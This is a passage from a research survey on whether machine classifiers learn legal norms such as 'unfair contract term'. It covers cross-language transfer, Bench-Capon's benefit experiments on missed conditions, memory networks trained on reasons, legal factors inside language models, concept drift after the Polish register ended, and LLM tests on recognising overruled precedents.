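Google's translations into English worked at least as well as a new set of labels in all three languages, though the improvement was statistically significant only for German. Opus-MT, a free neural translator, gave significant improvements in German and Italian but did worse in Polish. Joshua, an older system, lowered the scores by 9 to 12 points, while copying labels or translating the training contracts lowered them by about one or two. Galassi and colleagues deliberately used a simple word-based classifier, so the differences between methods are more informative than the scores.

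This experiment changed the language of the documents but kept much else the same. Every version came from the same 50 services, and at least 68 of the 150 German, Italian and Polish documents were translations of the English ones. The experts applied the same categories, based on EU law, in every language. Terms that a small German company drafted for German customers would probably be harder for an English classifier to judge.

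Even big platforms' contracts sometimes differ in substance between languages. Spotify's English terms, for example, made its privacy policy part of the agreement, while its German terms did not. Copying the English label to the German terms would therefore be wrong. Translating the German text and judging the translation avoids this mistake.

### New kinds of unfairness

No one seems to have published an experiment that removes a whole type of unfair clause from the training data and then tests whether a classifier can recognize it. No one seems to have trained a classifier on unfair-terms verdicts from one legal system and tested it on another's, either. The first experiment would take little work because the CLAUDETTE data are public. A researcher could delete every arbitration clause from the training contracts and count how many the classifier flags in the test contracts. A word-based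 classifier would probably do better if the missing type were content removal instead of arbitration, because content-removal clauses share phrases such as "sole discretion" with termination clauses, while arbitration clauses have their own vocabulary.

The closest evidence comes from human-rights law. *Zero-shot Transfer of Article-aware Legal Outcome Classification* (Santosh, Ichim and Grabmair, 2023) used about 11,000 cases from the European Court of Human Rights. Its program took the facts of a case and the text of one article of the European Convention on Human Rights, and predicted whether the court had found a violation of that article. With the text, the program could try to apply an article for which it had seen no verdicts.

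The researchers divided ten articles into two groups of five, trained the program on one group and tested it on both. They then tried to improve transfer to the second group with domain adaptation. They also gave the program case facts paired with the second group's articles, but without the outcomes, and trained it to represent cases in a way that varied less from article to article. The table shows the micro-F1 for violations.

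| Training articles include | Articles seen in training | New articles | New articles, with adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair trial, private life | 0.72 | 0.04 | 0.18 |
| Torture, liberty | 0.75 | 0.08 | 0.26 |

Without adaptation, the program was almost useless on new articles. Adaptation helped, but scores remained far below those for familiar articles. When the program had no exposure to the new articles before the test, the best adaptation method scored only 0.10.

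Two features of the data should have made the task easier. The court finalizes its statement of the facts only once it knows the outcome, so the wording may contain clues to it. The language model inside the program may also already have been trained on some of the test cases. But the model was small by current standards, and the researchers did not fine-tune it.

Transfer worked better between related rights. In a separate experiment, Santosh and colleagues tested the program on the right to property. With the better of two adaptation methods, it reached a micro-F1 of 0.75 after training on the rights to a fair trial and to private life, which the team's legal expert considered related to property, and 0.50 after training on the rights to life and liberty and the ban on torture. These figures appear to include correct findings of no violation, so they are not comparable with those in the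 table. They suggest that a classifier trained on one kind of unfair clause might recognize a closely related kind.

The question is harder to test with modern language models because they have been trained on a great deal of legal text. For example, OpenAI's o3-mini had high recall on the CLAUDETTE clauses, but this is not evidence that it can recognize a new kind of unfairness, because its instructions described the unfair types and its training data probably covered consumer law. A clean test would need a norm newer than the model's training data, or one the researchers invented.

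### Drafters who know the list

A register is public so that businesses can avoid the clauses on it, but they can also study it to find wording that a classifier will miss. Xu and colleagues showed in a laboratory that inserting a few out-of-place words could make their classifier pass most of the unfair clauses it had previously caught. Such insertions often look odd to a human reader, and a company would have little reason to put nonsense in a binding contract, so ordinary paraphrase is a more realistic threat. The classifier of Jablonowska and colleagues missed a termination clause in the terms of Ava, a health app, probably because the clause referred to terminating "the license" instead of the contract, though this wording was presumably not meant to evade detection.

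There seems to be no published evidence that companies reword clauses to get past these classifiers. But they have an incentive to, and a company with access to the classifier could test several drafts. Suppose the classifier has an 80% chance of catching each version of an unfair clause. If its errors on different versions are independent, the chance that at least one of five versions gets through is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. In practice the errors would be related, so the true figure could be lower. But the company needs only one version that works, which it can then use in all its contracts.

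The old Polish ban offered a partial legal defense because it extended to equivalent clauses. Rewording a clause without changing its effects could help a company avoid detection, but it did not make the clause lawful. Developers could also add reworded versions of listed clauses to the training data, or have a language model summarize what a clause does before another program judges it. Xu and colleagues did not test a defense, and no one seems to have measured how well either method would work on unfair terms. Keeping the training data secret would make attacks harder, since part of the attack required only those data, but it would defeat the purpose of a register.

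### Searching contracts and clearing them

The difficulty of the legal judgment can affect scores more than how unfamiliar the contract is, which is why the German sentence test produced lower scores than the test on unseen travel companies. A high score in a new industry or language is therefore good evidence only for labels that require a similar kind of judgment.

The results support using a trained classifier to search new contracts for types of unfair clause that experts have already identified, but not treating a contract as fair just because the classifier flagged nothing in it. An authority that relies on such a tool could have lawyers read a random sample of the clauses the tool passed to estimate how many unfair ones it misses. Any new kinds of unfair clause the lawyers found could be added to the training data.

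## Does high accuracy show that the norm was learned?

A program can match almost every recorded verdict and still ignore some of the conditions that make those verdicts correct. These conditions are the verdicts' rationale. Nobody can fully check whether a classifier has learned the rationale of "unfair", because nobody has a complete list of what makes a contract term unfair. The clearest evidence comes from an experiment with an invented norm whose conditions were all known.

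### A benefit with six conditions

Bench-Capon (1993), in *Neural Networks and Open Texture*, made up a welfare benefit that helps pensioners with the cost of visiting a husband or wife in hospital. An applicant had to meet six conditions:

- be of pensionable age, which was 60 for women and 65 for men
- have paid contributions in at least four of the last five years
- be married to the patient
- not be absent from the UK
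- have no more than £3,000 in capital
- live within 50 miles of the hospital if the patient was staying there, or farther away if the patient was an out-patient

Bench-Capon generated 2,400 applicants for training. Half met all six conditions. The other 1,200 formed six groups of 200, one for each condition. Everyone in a group failed that group's condition and met or failed the other five at random. Each applicant had 12 relevant attributes, such as age and sex, and 52 irrelevant ones. Bench-Capon trained three neural networks on the attributes and verdicts, without giving them the conditions.

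On 2,000 new applicants generated in the same way, the networks were right 99.25%, 98.90% and 98.75% of the time. A second test used applicants who met every condition except, in some cases, the one about age. Two of the networks classified nearly all of these applicants as eligible, including young children. The third, which was the least accurate of the three, took some account of age, but its age limit was far too low and differed by 15 years between men and women instead of five. None of the three networks applied the rule about distance.

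### Why the missing conditions cost so little

Most ineligible applicants in these data failed several conditions. Here are six invented applicants and the verdicts of a program that ignores age but applies the other five conditions perfectly.

| Applicant | Conditions failed | Correct verdict | Program that ignores age |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | none | pay | pay |
| B | age, marriage, capital | refuse | refuse |
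| C | age, contributions | refuse | refuse |
| D | contributions, absence, distance | refuse | refuse |
| E | age, capital, absence, distance | refuse | refuse |
| F | age | refuse | pay |

Four of the six are too young, but the program gets only F wrong. Applicants like F were rare in the experiment. Suppose each of the 200 applicants generated to be too young had a 50% chance of meeting each of the other five conditions. Only 1 in 32, or about six, would meet all five, so ignoring age would cause about six errors in 2,400 cases.

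Bench-Capon used the same assumption to work out what happens when a program checks only four of the six conditions. It correctly refuses the 800 applicants generated to fail one of those four. Of the other 400, half happen to fail the first condition it checks, half of the remaining 200 fail the second, and so on. The program therefore refuses another 200 + 100 + 50 + 25 = 375 and wrongly pays 25.

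| Conditions the program knows | Ineligible applicants refused (of 1,200) | Accuracy on all 2,400 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 700 | 79.2% |
| 2 | 1,000 | 91.7% |
| 3 | 1,125 | 96.9% |
| 4 | 1,175 | 99.0% |

The networks' accuracy was almost exactly what applying only four conditions would give. To confirm the explanation, Bench-Capon tested them on single-failure cases, in which every ineligible applicant failed exactly one condition. Their accuracy fell to between 72% and 77%. If half the applicants in this test were eligible, a network that ignored two conditions and applied the other four perfectly would have scored 83%, so the networks must also have applied some of the other four badly.

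Bench-Capon then trained three new networks on single-failure cases. One never got much above 80%, but the other two scored about 98% on the single-failure test. They still set the age limits 15 years too low, at 45 and 50, but the gap between women and men was now correct. On the original test they scored about 99%, as the earlier networks had. Scores on that test therefore didn't show which networks had learned the better rationale, so he concluded that "success is no guide as to the correctness of the rationale".

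### The experiment repeated in 2021

Steging, Renooij and Verheij (2021), in *Discovering the Rationale of Decisions*, repeated the experiment with modern software and added much larger training sets. They also built two tests that each isolated one condition. In the age test, applicants met all the other conditions, so a network could do well only if it had learned the age limits. Steging and colleagues compare this to unit testing, in which programmers check one component of a program at a time.

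The table shows the average accuracy of the simplest network over 50 runs. In "ordinary" cases, ineligible applicants could fail several conditions, and failed about four on average.

| Training cases | Ordinary test | Single-failure test | Age test | Distance test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 ordinary | 99.0% | 72.4% | 52.1% | 50.1% |
| 2,400 single-failure | 96.1% | 90.5% | 86.4% | 85.8% |
| 50,000 ordinary | 99.8% | 81.0% | 60.2% | 64.4% |
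| 50,000 single-failure | 99.6% | 98.5% | 98.5% | 97.2% |

A network that treats the distance rule as always met scores 50% on the distance test, so the network in the top row had learned nothing about distance. Training on 20 times as many ordinary cases helped only a little. The network trained on 2,400 single-failure cases learned the two conditions much better than the one trained on 50,000 ordinary cases, but a developer who looked only at the ordinary test would choose the one trained on 50,000.

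The networks could learn both conditions. When Steging and colleagues removed the other four conditions and the irrelevant attributes, accuracy was about 98% or more on every test, even after training on ordinary cases. With only two conditions, many more applicants failed just one of them.

Steging and colleagues found a similar problem with a real law, the Dutch rules on when someone must repair the damage done by a wrongful act. They described cases by ten yes-or-no features, which allow 1,024 combinations, and trained networks on 500 cases covering about a third of them. The networks were 98% to 99% accurate on ordinary tests, but they largely ignored imputability, the condition that the act can be attributed to the person. The researchers report that the most complex network wrongly imposed a duty in 87.5% of the cases that failed only this condition. That network's 91% accuracy on the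 imputability test implies a lower figure, about two thirds, which is still a serious failure.

This is because the training data contain few cases that test imputability separately. Of the 912 combinations that create no duty, only 16 fail on imputability alone. The 250 no-duty cases in a training set would include about four of these, too few to make much difference to the network's overall accuracy.

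### Does the result apply to open-textured norms?

Unlike "unfair", the benefit had precise conditions. In 1999 the legal scholar Dan Hunter objected that Bench-Capon's networks merely simulated rules somebody had already written down. Verheij, who later helped replicate the experiment, replied in a 2012 commentary that Hunter had missed its importance, since it shows that patterns in past decisions do not determine the rules behind them. But he agreed that the networks lacked much of what matters in law, such as a way to respond to new circumstances or landmark precedents.

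The result is more worrying because the conditions were precise. If a program can miss an exact age limit without lowering its score, it can miss a vaguer requirement such as reasonable notice too. Bench-Capon also ran similar experiments with vaguer conditions and got broadly the same results.

The size of the effect depends on how often real cases fail on one condition alone. Bench-Capon thought benefit claims might often fail this way, because people with no chance of qualifying tend not to apply. Contract disputes could be similar if companies settle the cases they are sure to lose. But the Polish register has hundreds of copies of one easily recognized clause, and a program probably learns little from them about subtler defects.

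### What CLAUDETTE's word pairs show

With a word-based classifier, researchers can at least see which phrases it relies on. Lippi and colleagues took the training sentences that determine the boundary between the two classes in CLAUDETTE's classifiers. They looked for word pairs that were much more common in the potentially unfair sentences than in the others. Some of the most distinctive pairs were "sole discretion", "any time", "reserves the", "we may", "terminate your", "these terms" and "the services".

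Some of these pairs are close to legal reasons. A program that gives weight to "sole discretion", for example, uses evidence that the annotators also used when they graded termination and content-removal clauses. Other pairs, such as "the services", mostly indicate a sentence's topic and provide little evidence about fairness.

The list of word pairs doesn't show whether the classifier's verdict depends on who has the discretion. "We may end this contract at any time" and "You may end this contract at any time" share most of their words but deserve different verdicts. A classifier that adds up word weights can give "you may" a negative weight, but that weight then applies in every sentence, whatever the customer is allowed to do. Bench-Capon noted that legal factors often interact in ways such a sum cannot capture. In his example of a benefit, living far from the hospital counts in favor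 of one applicant and against another. Testing CLAUDETTE on pairs of sentences that differ only in who has the discretion would be more informative than the list, but Lippi and colleagues report no such test.

Some phrases predict verdicts without being reasons for them. Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction*, studied 33,158 claims from the UK Employment Tribunal. Their programs used short summaries of the facts to predict who won, but the summaries came from judgments written after the tribunal had decided. Among 5,000 three-word phrases, the researchers identified 200 that could reveal the result, such as "respondents failed to". A classifier that used only those 200 phrases outperformed law PhD students who had read the same summaries.

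Removing the phrases before training barely reduced the score. Watson and colleagues conclude that programs can still extract useful information without the shortcuts. This is plausible, but some of the remaining phrases may be shortcuts too. A language model chose the 200 phrases, and when two legal experts checked a sample of 30, its choices matched one expert's judgments on 67% and the other's on 53%. Contract clauses are less likely to contain such shortcuts because companies write them before any court has ruled.

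### Training on reasons as well as verdicts

One remedy is to give the program the reasons during training. Ruggeri, Lagioia and colleagues did this in *Detecting and explaining unfairness in consumer contracts through memory networks* (2021), using an enlarged CLAUDETTE collection of 100 contracts. Legal experts wrote between 7 and 28 possible reasons for each of five types of clause. The preprint, *Memory networks for consumer protection*, lists them. For example, Academia.edu's terms let the company change them "at any time and without prior notice". The experts linked this clause to two reasons: the company can make changes for any reason, and it need not notify the consumer.

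A memory network stores the reasons as text. It compares a new clause with each reason and gives that reason a weight between 0 and 1. It then uses the weighted sum of the reasons, together with the clause, to classify the clause as fair or unfair.

The researchers trained one version without saying which reasons applied to which clause. They trained another with the experts' matches, which added a penalty unless each correct reason outweighed each incorrect one by at least 0.5:

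penalty = max(0, 0.5 − weight of correct reason + weight of incorrect reason)

For example, if the weights are 0.7 and 0.4, the penalty is 0.2. The table shows the F1 score on unfair clauses and how often the version trained with matches selected at least one correct reason for an unfair clause. The last column shows how often someone would be right by always naming the most common reason.

| Type of clause | F1, word-based classifier | F1, reasons without matches | F1, reasons with matches | Correct reason selected | Most common reason |
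|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitration | 0.350 | 0.503 | 0.526 | 50.0% | 69.8% |
| Unilateral change | 0.673 | 0.670 | 0.665 | 80.5% | 83.7% |
| Content removal | 0.538 | 0.596 | 0.606 | 9.3% | 54.6% |
| Limitation of liability | 0.636 | 0.649 | 0.659 | 14.5% | 67.6% |
| Unilateral termination | 0.636 | 0.664 | 0.666 | 63.1% | 38.8% |

The memory networks did much better than the word-based classifier on arbitration, somewhat better on content removal, and little or no better on the other categories. For content removal and liability, the network usually selected no reason. The good result for termination is weaker than it looks, because the network could select several reasons and only one had to be correct. Its top-ranked reason was correct 38.7% of the time, no better than always choosing the most common reason.

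The results for termination clauses also agree with Bench-Capon's finding. The network trained without matches used no stored reason for any unfair termination clause, while the one trained with matches used stored reasons for nearly all of them. Their F1 scores were 0.664 and 0.666, so a reader could not tell from the scores which network was using reasons.

### Asking an expert about the hardest cases

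Writing reasons for every case takes a lot of work. In *Argument Based Machine Learning Applied to Law*, Možina, Žabkar and colleagues (2006) needed reasons for only seven cases. They used Bench-Capon's benefit data and a program that learns explicit rules, such as "if capital is over 2,900, refuse". From 1,680 training cases, the program learned six rules that were 99% accurate on new cases. But the rules left out distance and covered only one of the ten pairs of missed contributions that should lead to refusal, and one rule wrongly refused everyone over 89.

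The researchers then repeated four steps:

1. The program finds the training case that it most often gets wrong in practice runs.
2. An expert explains the verdict in that case, for example by saying that the applicant lived too far from the hospital.
3. The program learns new rules, at least one of which must cover the case and include the expert's reason.
4. The process starts again, until the practice runs produce no more errors.

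After seven explanations, the program had learned both distance rules, though with a slightly inaccurate threshold, and more of the contribution rules. It no longer had the wrong rule. Accuracy rose only from 99% to 99.8%, a much smaller improvement than the one in the rules.

The explanations also made the program less sensitive to wrong verdicts. When the researchers replaced 20% of the training verdicts with random ones, accuracy was 92.0% with the explanations and 88.7% without them.

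But the program never learned that the age limit was higher for men. Every man between 60 and 65 who was refused in the training data also failed another condition, so the missing rule caused no errors for an expert to explain. Možina and colleagues warn that accurate programs with incomplete rules can make systematic errors about particular classes of people. This program would wrongly grant the benefit to men of 60 to 64 who met the other conditions.

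The method suits law because courts and officials usually justify their decisions. The Polish register omits some of those justifications, so developers would need to find the original judgments or ask lawyers to supply the reasons.

### Cases that differ in one condition

Contrasting pairs can expose a missing condition directly. Only one case in each pair meets the condition, and the two are otherwise as similar as possible. *PROSE* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) contains 11,478 pairs built from Chinese criminal cases, covering 261 charges. In each pair, the facts of one case establish the charge, while the other case has a changed detail that prevents its facts from doing so. Criminal-law annotators inspected a sample of the altered cases.

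Language models sometimes gave a guilty verdict in both cases of a pair. Making a model more lenient would correct some of these errors, but it could also turn correct guilty verdicts into wrong acquittals. Testing on pairs shows whether a model has only become more lenient, because it has to change one verdict and keep the other to get both right.

Wang and colleagues found this trade-off when they altered the internal activations of Qwen3-8B, a small language model. Their methods reversed 71% to 83% of the wrong guilty verdicts they tested, but also weakened the model's support for the correct guilty verdict in the paired case. They reduced but did not eliminate this side effect by removing the part of the alteration that most affected correct guilty verdicts. Their final method, which changes the model permanently, corrected wrong verdicts while preserving right ones better than the alternatives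 they tried.

Developers could make similar pairs from contract clauses. One clause might let a company change its terms without notice, and the other might be identical except that it requires 30 days' notice. A lawyer would have to confirm that the notice changes the verdict, since the clause could still be unfair for another reason. Pairs can only test conditions that somebody has thought of, as Bench-Capon pointed out about his own tests. They could therefore show that a program ignores a known condition for "unfair", but not that it has learned the whole norm.

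### Legal factors inside language models

The networks in the benefit experiments were tiny and had no earlier training on legal text. Language models are trained on a great deal of it, so they may already represent the relevant factors before being given any cases from a register. Zhang and Ashley (2026), in *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?*, tested this with the 26 factors of CATO, the trade-secret program that followed HYPO. One factor is that the owner took no security measures, and another is that a competitor could work out the secret by taking the product apart.

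They used language models to write and label 6,992 short passages that each expressed a factor, and 901 that expressed none. They then fed the passages to three small open models and recorded the activations, which are the numbers a model computes as it processes text. For each factor, they trained a simple classifier to tell from the activations whether the factor was present. They measured the classifiers by AUC, the chance that a classifier gives a higher score to a random passage with the factor than to a random one without it, which is 0.5 for guessing.

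The best classifiers scored between 0.998 and 1.000 for every factor in all three models. The researchers also broke the activations into thousands of features. A single feature, at its best location, reached an AUC between 0.86 and 1.00, depending on the factor and model. Five well-chosen features averaged about 0.99, compared with 0.53 to 0.58 for five random ones.

These results show that the information is present, but the models may have picked up the wording rather than the legal idea. A classifier that only counted words and word pairs also scored almost perfectly on the same passages. In the smallest model, one feature was the best indicator both that somebody could reverse-engineer a product and that somebody had done so, which CATO treats as separate factors.

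Zhang and Ashley did not test whether the models use this information when they answer legal questions. Bench-Capon's networks received every applicant's age as an input, but two ignored it. Zhang and Ashley propose suppressing or amplifying a feature to see whether the model's answers change. They also suggest using passages that change a legally important fact but keep similar wording, to help separate the factor from the words that usually express it.

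### When finding suspicious clauses is enough

A program may not need the right rationale if a person makes the decision. Lippi and colleagues designed CLAUDETTE to find clauses for a senior lawyer to assess. If "sole discretion" often appears in unfair clauses, searching for it saves the lawyer time, and she can dismiss any wrong flags. For this purpose, a good score on contracts like those she will check is strong evidence that the program is useful.

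This defense does not cover the clauses that the program passes, because the lawyer may never read them. If the program ignores a condition, it will tend to miss clauses that are unfair only because of that condition, in contract after contract. The overall score may still be high if such clauses are rare in the test data.

They may also become more common. If companies remove the defects that a register has made obvious but keep a less familiar one, the program's score could fall sharply even though the law is the same. The benefit networks had a similar drop, from 99% on ordinary cases to between 72% and 77% on single-failure ones.

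The rationale also matters if people rely on the program's explanation or act on its verdict without review. The Polish authority's tool matches flagged clauses with stored reasons and drafts a letter to the company, so an official who checks only the verdict could send the wrong reason. Consumers could paste a contract into CLAUDETTE's website, and most of them have no senior lawyer to check the result.

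Before relying on such a tool, a developer could have lawyers write clauses that each have one known defect, then report the share of clauses the tool misses for each defect. Reviewers would then know which kinds of clause they still need to find themselves.

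## What happens when the meaning of the norm changes?

A program that has learned every condition that makes a contract term unfair can still start giving wrong verdicts if courts later change those conditions. Its scores can also fall for a more ordinary reason, such as companies writing new kinds of clauses. The two causes can look the same in a test score, but a developer needs different data to detect each.

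### New cases and new verdicts

Let x be the facts of a case, including the text of the clause, and y the right verdict on it. P(x) describes how common each kind of case is, and P(y | x) how likely each verdict is on given facts. Their product describes the labeled cases that a classifier can meet:

P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y | x)

A change in P(x) is a change in caseload. If more companies sell by subscription, more contracts will contain automatic-renewal clauses, but each clause is as fair or unfair as before. A change in P(y | x) is concept drift, in which the same facts get a different verdict. Spain's Supreme Court caused such a change when it set its two-point limit on default interest in consumer loans. A three-point surcharge is now automatically unfair, whereas earlier courts applied the general test and could have upheld it.

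Suppose an authority decides on 100 change clauses a year, and a classifier flags every clause that gives no notice and passes the rest. The last two columns show alternative versions of the second year.

| | First year | Second year, new caseload | Second year, new verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clauses with notice | 80 | 50 | 80 |
| Share of these that is unfair | 10% | 10% | 40% |
| Clauses without notice | 20 | 50 | 20 |
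| Share of these that is unfair | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Unfair clauses in total | 26 | 50 | 50 |
| Classifier's accuracy | 90% | 90% | 66% |

The number of unfair clauses rises from 26 to 50 in both versions. A developer could detect the new caseload by collecting contracts and counting the clauses that lack notice. In the last column, the contracts look the same as in the first year, and only the new decisions differ. Collecting more unlabeled contracts would not reveal the drift, nor would retesting the classifier on the old verdicts, where it would still score 90%.

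The new decisions must also concern similar facts. Santosh, Vuong and Grabmair (2024) point out in *ChronosLex* that proving a change in human-rights law would require several nearly identical cases with different outcomes, which are hard to find. Changes in contract law may be easier to study because companies copy each other's clauses. These near-copies inflate test scores, but they would be useful here, provided the surrounding contracts and markets were also similar.

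Courts keep issuing decisions that an old list lacks. *Limitation periods and restitution after loan invalidity* (2026), from a consumer-law blog, covers a February 2026 CJEU ruling on a Polish mortgage. The interest rate was a fixed margin of 1.85% plus WIBOR, a benchmark based on rates between Polish banks. The court confirmed that national courts may review such a term for fairness if the law leaves the choice of benchmark or margin to the bank. It also held that the bank did not have to explain the benchmark's methodology. The bank's description was transparent enough if it gave all the information EU mortgage law requires and nothing misleading.

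Some new rulings about unfair terms don't change any labels. For example, three CJEU judgments of 16 April 2026 dealt with banks' claims to get their capital back after a loan contract is found invalid. They affect what happens after a court finds a term unfair, but not which terms are unfair.

### The end of the Polish register

The Polish register can no longer supply new decisions. Its legal basis ended on 17 April 2026, a date parliament set in 2015. UOKiK had twice proposed keeping the register for another 20 years, as part of a bill to deregulate business. It argued that companies could use the register to check their own contracts for risky clauses. Parliament left the proposal out of the act it passed in May 2025.

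The authority wrote in a January 2026 letter that it wanted the data to stay available to consumers. It is unclear whether the database remained online after April. Anyone with a copy can still train a classifier on it, but the clauses alone are not enough to study drift. The official version that launched in 2019 let users search by court and date of entry, according to beinsured.pl's *UOKiK updated the illegal clauses register* (2019).

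The repeal removed the provision on keeping the register, but it did not make the listed clauses fair, because the civil code's test for abusive terms is a separate rule. It also removed the official process for correcting the list, and a list that is no longer updated cannot meet the CJEU's requirement of prompt updates.

A classifier trained on the list now estimates how a Warsaw court would have ruled on the clauses that plaintiffs brought to it, mostly between 2002 and 2016. Its estimates may still be a good guide to head-office court clauses, on which the law seems stable. A careful developer would describe a flagged clause as "similar to a clause that a court rejected in 2009" instead of "abusive under current law".

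The authority's own decisions are the obvious source of updates. UOKiK issued 530 consumer-protection decisions in 2025, though only some of them concerned contract terms. Adding these decisions creates two problems for detecting changes in the norm. First, a court made the old decisions and an administrative authority makes the new ones, so a different verdict on a similar clause might reflect the change of decision-maker rather than a change in the norm. Second, neither source records clauses that were found fair, so the combined data could show "abusive" spreading to new kinds of clauses, but not that a clause once on the list had become acceptable.

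### Testing on later cases

Researchers usually measure the effect of time by comparing two ways of dividing their data. A random split mixes old and new documents in both the training and test sets. A chronological split trains on older documents and tests on newer ones, which is closer to how people use a classifier.

*Improved Multi-label Classification under Temporal Concept Drift* (Chalkidis and Søgaard, 2022) makes this comparison with 36,500 UK laws, 65,000 EU laws and 100,000 biomedical articles. In the chronological split of the UK laws, the training set ended in 2002 and the test set began in 2008. The program, a small version of BERT, had to assign topics such as health care or finance to each document. The table gives the program's micro-F1.

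| Documents | Topics | Random split | Chronological split |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK laws | 18 | 0.89 | 0.80 |
| UK laws | 69 | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| EU laws | 20 | 0.87 | 0.79 |
| EU laws | 100 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| Biomedical articles | 16 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Biomedical articles | 112 | 0.72 | 0.69 |

The program lost eight or nine points on the laws but only one to three on the biomedical articles. Chalkidis and Søgaard call the cause "temporal concept drift", but they mainly mean that some topics became more common and others rarer. The labels identify subjects rather than verdicts, so the experiment cannot show that any legal norm changed its meaning.

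Changes in topic frequency may not explain the whole loss either. Topic frequencies shifted most, relative to a random split, in the biomedical articles with 16 topics, yet the score there barely fell. Santosh and colleagues found that the vocabulary used under the same label also changes over time. Near-copies could contribute too, since a random split can put one of two similar laws from the same month in the training set and the other in the test set.

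Two other datasets show the same pattern. In *EUROPA* (2024), a program generated keyphrases for judgments of the EU's courts, and a random split raised its F1 by 14.1 points for phrases that appeared in the text. In *MultiEURLEX* (2021), a program's scores on EU laws fell with each later period but stayed stable under a random split. Neither task involved predicting a verdict, so these losses are not evidence of changed legal standards.

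Human-rights cases provide a closer test because their labels are verdicts. *JURI SAYS*, by Medvedeva, Xu and colleagues, presents a website that predicts pending judgments of the European Court of Human Rights and compares the predictions with the court's decisions. In an earlier experiment, members of the same team trained word-based classifiers to predict whether the court had found a violation. The team used equal numbers of violations and non-violations, so random guessing would be right half the time.

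With a random split, the classifiers averaged 77% accuracy on the articles about torture, fair trial and private life. Accuracy was lower when the team trained them on cases up to 2013 and tested them on cases from 2014 to 2017, and lower still when the training cases ended in 2005 and the test cases came from 2016 and 2017. The averages in these tests on later cases ranged from 58% to 68%.

The team also trained classifiers on equally small samples from all periods, and these did almost as well as the original ones, so the smaller training set does not explain the drop in the test on 2014 to 2017. But the experiment with the ten-year gap had far fewer training cases, for example 112 instead of 356 on torture, which probably explains part of the drop there.

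The equal numbers of violations and non-violations also rule out a change in how often the court finds a violation, but not a change in the kinds of cases it hears. For example, the right to private life covers correspondence, which takes very different forms than it did a few decades ago. The classifiers' accuracy on private life dropped sharply over the ten-year gap, and the team suspected that the issues under that article had evolved more than those under other articles. The court could have been hearing new kinds of facts, deciding familiar facts differently, or both, and the experiment cannot distinguish between these.

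Santosh and colleagues sorted about 9,000 judgments from 2001 to 2016 by date, then trained one program on the older half and another on the newer half. They tested both on predicting which articles the court had found violated in judgments from 2017 to 2019.

| Training cases | Micro-F1 | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Older half | 0.63 | 0.48 |
| Newer half | 0.65 | 0.52 |
| All | 0.67 | 0.53 |

Newer cases were somewhat more useful than older ones, but using both worked best. This experiment cannot separate changes in the norm's meaning from changes in the caseload either. Santosh and colleagues acknowledge that finding the causes of drift in large legal datasets may not be feasible without a specific event to study and substantial legal expertise.

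No published study seems to have tested an unfair-terms classifier on later terms than those it was trained on. The original CLAUDETTE data could not be used for this because it includes only the latest version of each contract. The Polish entries have dates, so a researcher could train a classifier on those up to 2010 and measure its recall on later ones. This test could not measure false alarms, since every entry is an unfair term.

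### Detecting a change in doctrine

Early programs for legal reasoning mostly ignored time. CATO, for example, gave equal status to cases from 1945 onward, regardless of state or level of court, as Al-Abdulkarim, Atkinson and Bench-Capon explain in *Accommodating Change*. In 1995 Donald Berman and Carole Hafner proposed looking for "red flags", signs that a stable line of cases is about to shift and that courts may refine or overturn its precedents. They also wanted programs to record the purposes behind a rule and a court's intermediate conclusions, since a later court might reject only one of those conclusions.

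Edwina Rissland, who had helped build HYPO, and M. Timur Friedman studied the same problem. They represented a body of cases as a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that leads to a verdict, and described changes in the law as changes to the tree. Al-Abdulkarim and colleagues sort these changes into four types, shown here with invented contract examples.

| Type of change | Example |
|---|---|
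| Broadening | A change clause used to be unfair only if it gave neither notice nor a right to leave. Now lacking either one is enough. |
| Narrowing | Lacking either one used to be enough. Now the clause must lack both. |
| Priority | A right to leave used to outweigh a lack of notice. Now it does not. |
| Effect | Arbitration used to count in the company's favor as a cheap way to settle disputes. Now it counts against the company. |

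Comparing a tree built from older cases with one built from newer cases would show where the verdicts differ. In American law on car searches, for example, the original 1925 case did not discuss privacy, but by 1976 courts had accepted that people expect less of it in a car. A tree built from the early cases would therefore lack a question about privacy that later courts considered important.

But a new branch can also appear because courts have met new facts. In *Three Decades of Doctrinal Evolution in U.S. Bankruptcy Law*, Huang analyzed which sections of the bankruptcy code judges cited together in about 6,500 opinions on company reorganizations. Until 2005, judges mostly handled questions about running or selling a company separately from questions about which creditors to pay. From 2006 to 2017, they increasingly cited the sections on both kinds of question together. Huang describes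 this as an evolution of doctrine but links it to new deals that bundled both questions, so judges may have been applying the same rules to different transactions.

Explicit overrulings are much clearer evidence, because the court declares that an earlier decision is no longer good law, but they are rare. Britain's House of Lords gained the power to depart from its own precedents in 1966 and used it fewer than 20 times in the next 40 years, while hearing 80 or 90 cases a year. In *R v G* (2003), for example, it overruled *Caldwell* on what counts as reckless. Judges sometimes disagree about whether they have overruled anything. In *California v. Acevedo*, a 1991 case about searching containers in cars, the US Supreme Court's majority denied that it was enlarging the exception for cars, and the dissenting judges insisted that it was.

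Zhang, Savelka and Ashley (2025), in *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?*, tested whether language models could recognize explicit overruling. They used 236 pairs of US Supreme Court cases in which the majority in the later case said it was overruling the earlier one. Each model received the full text of the later case, typically about 17,600 words, and had three tasks: name every case that the decision overruled, say whether the later case had overruled the earlier one, and say whether the earlier case had overruled the later one, which is impossible.

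| Model | Named the overruled cases | Confirmed the overruling | Rejected the reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 71% | 75% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73% | 42% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33% | 6% | 63% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 1% | 12% | 92% |
| Qwen3 235B | 2% | 1% | 97% |

A model that always answered "false" would score 100% in the last column, so the high scores there mean little. The correct answer for the task in the middle column was always "true", so those scores do not measure how often a model would report an overruling that never happened. On that task, GPT-5 wrongly denied 55 overrulings, while Gemini 2.5 Pro answered "unknown" 131 times.

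On the naming task, some models gave only one of several overruled cases or picked a case the court had merely mentioned. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite once answered that a 1914 decision had overruled one from 1925. GPT-5 named the right cases for 82% of the decisions since 1954 but only 35% of those before 1882, a group of just 17.

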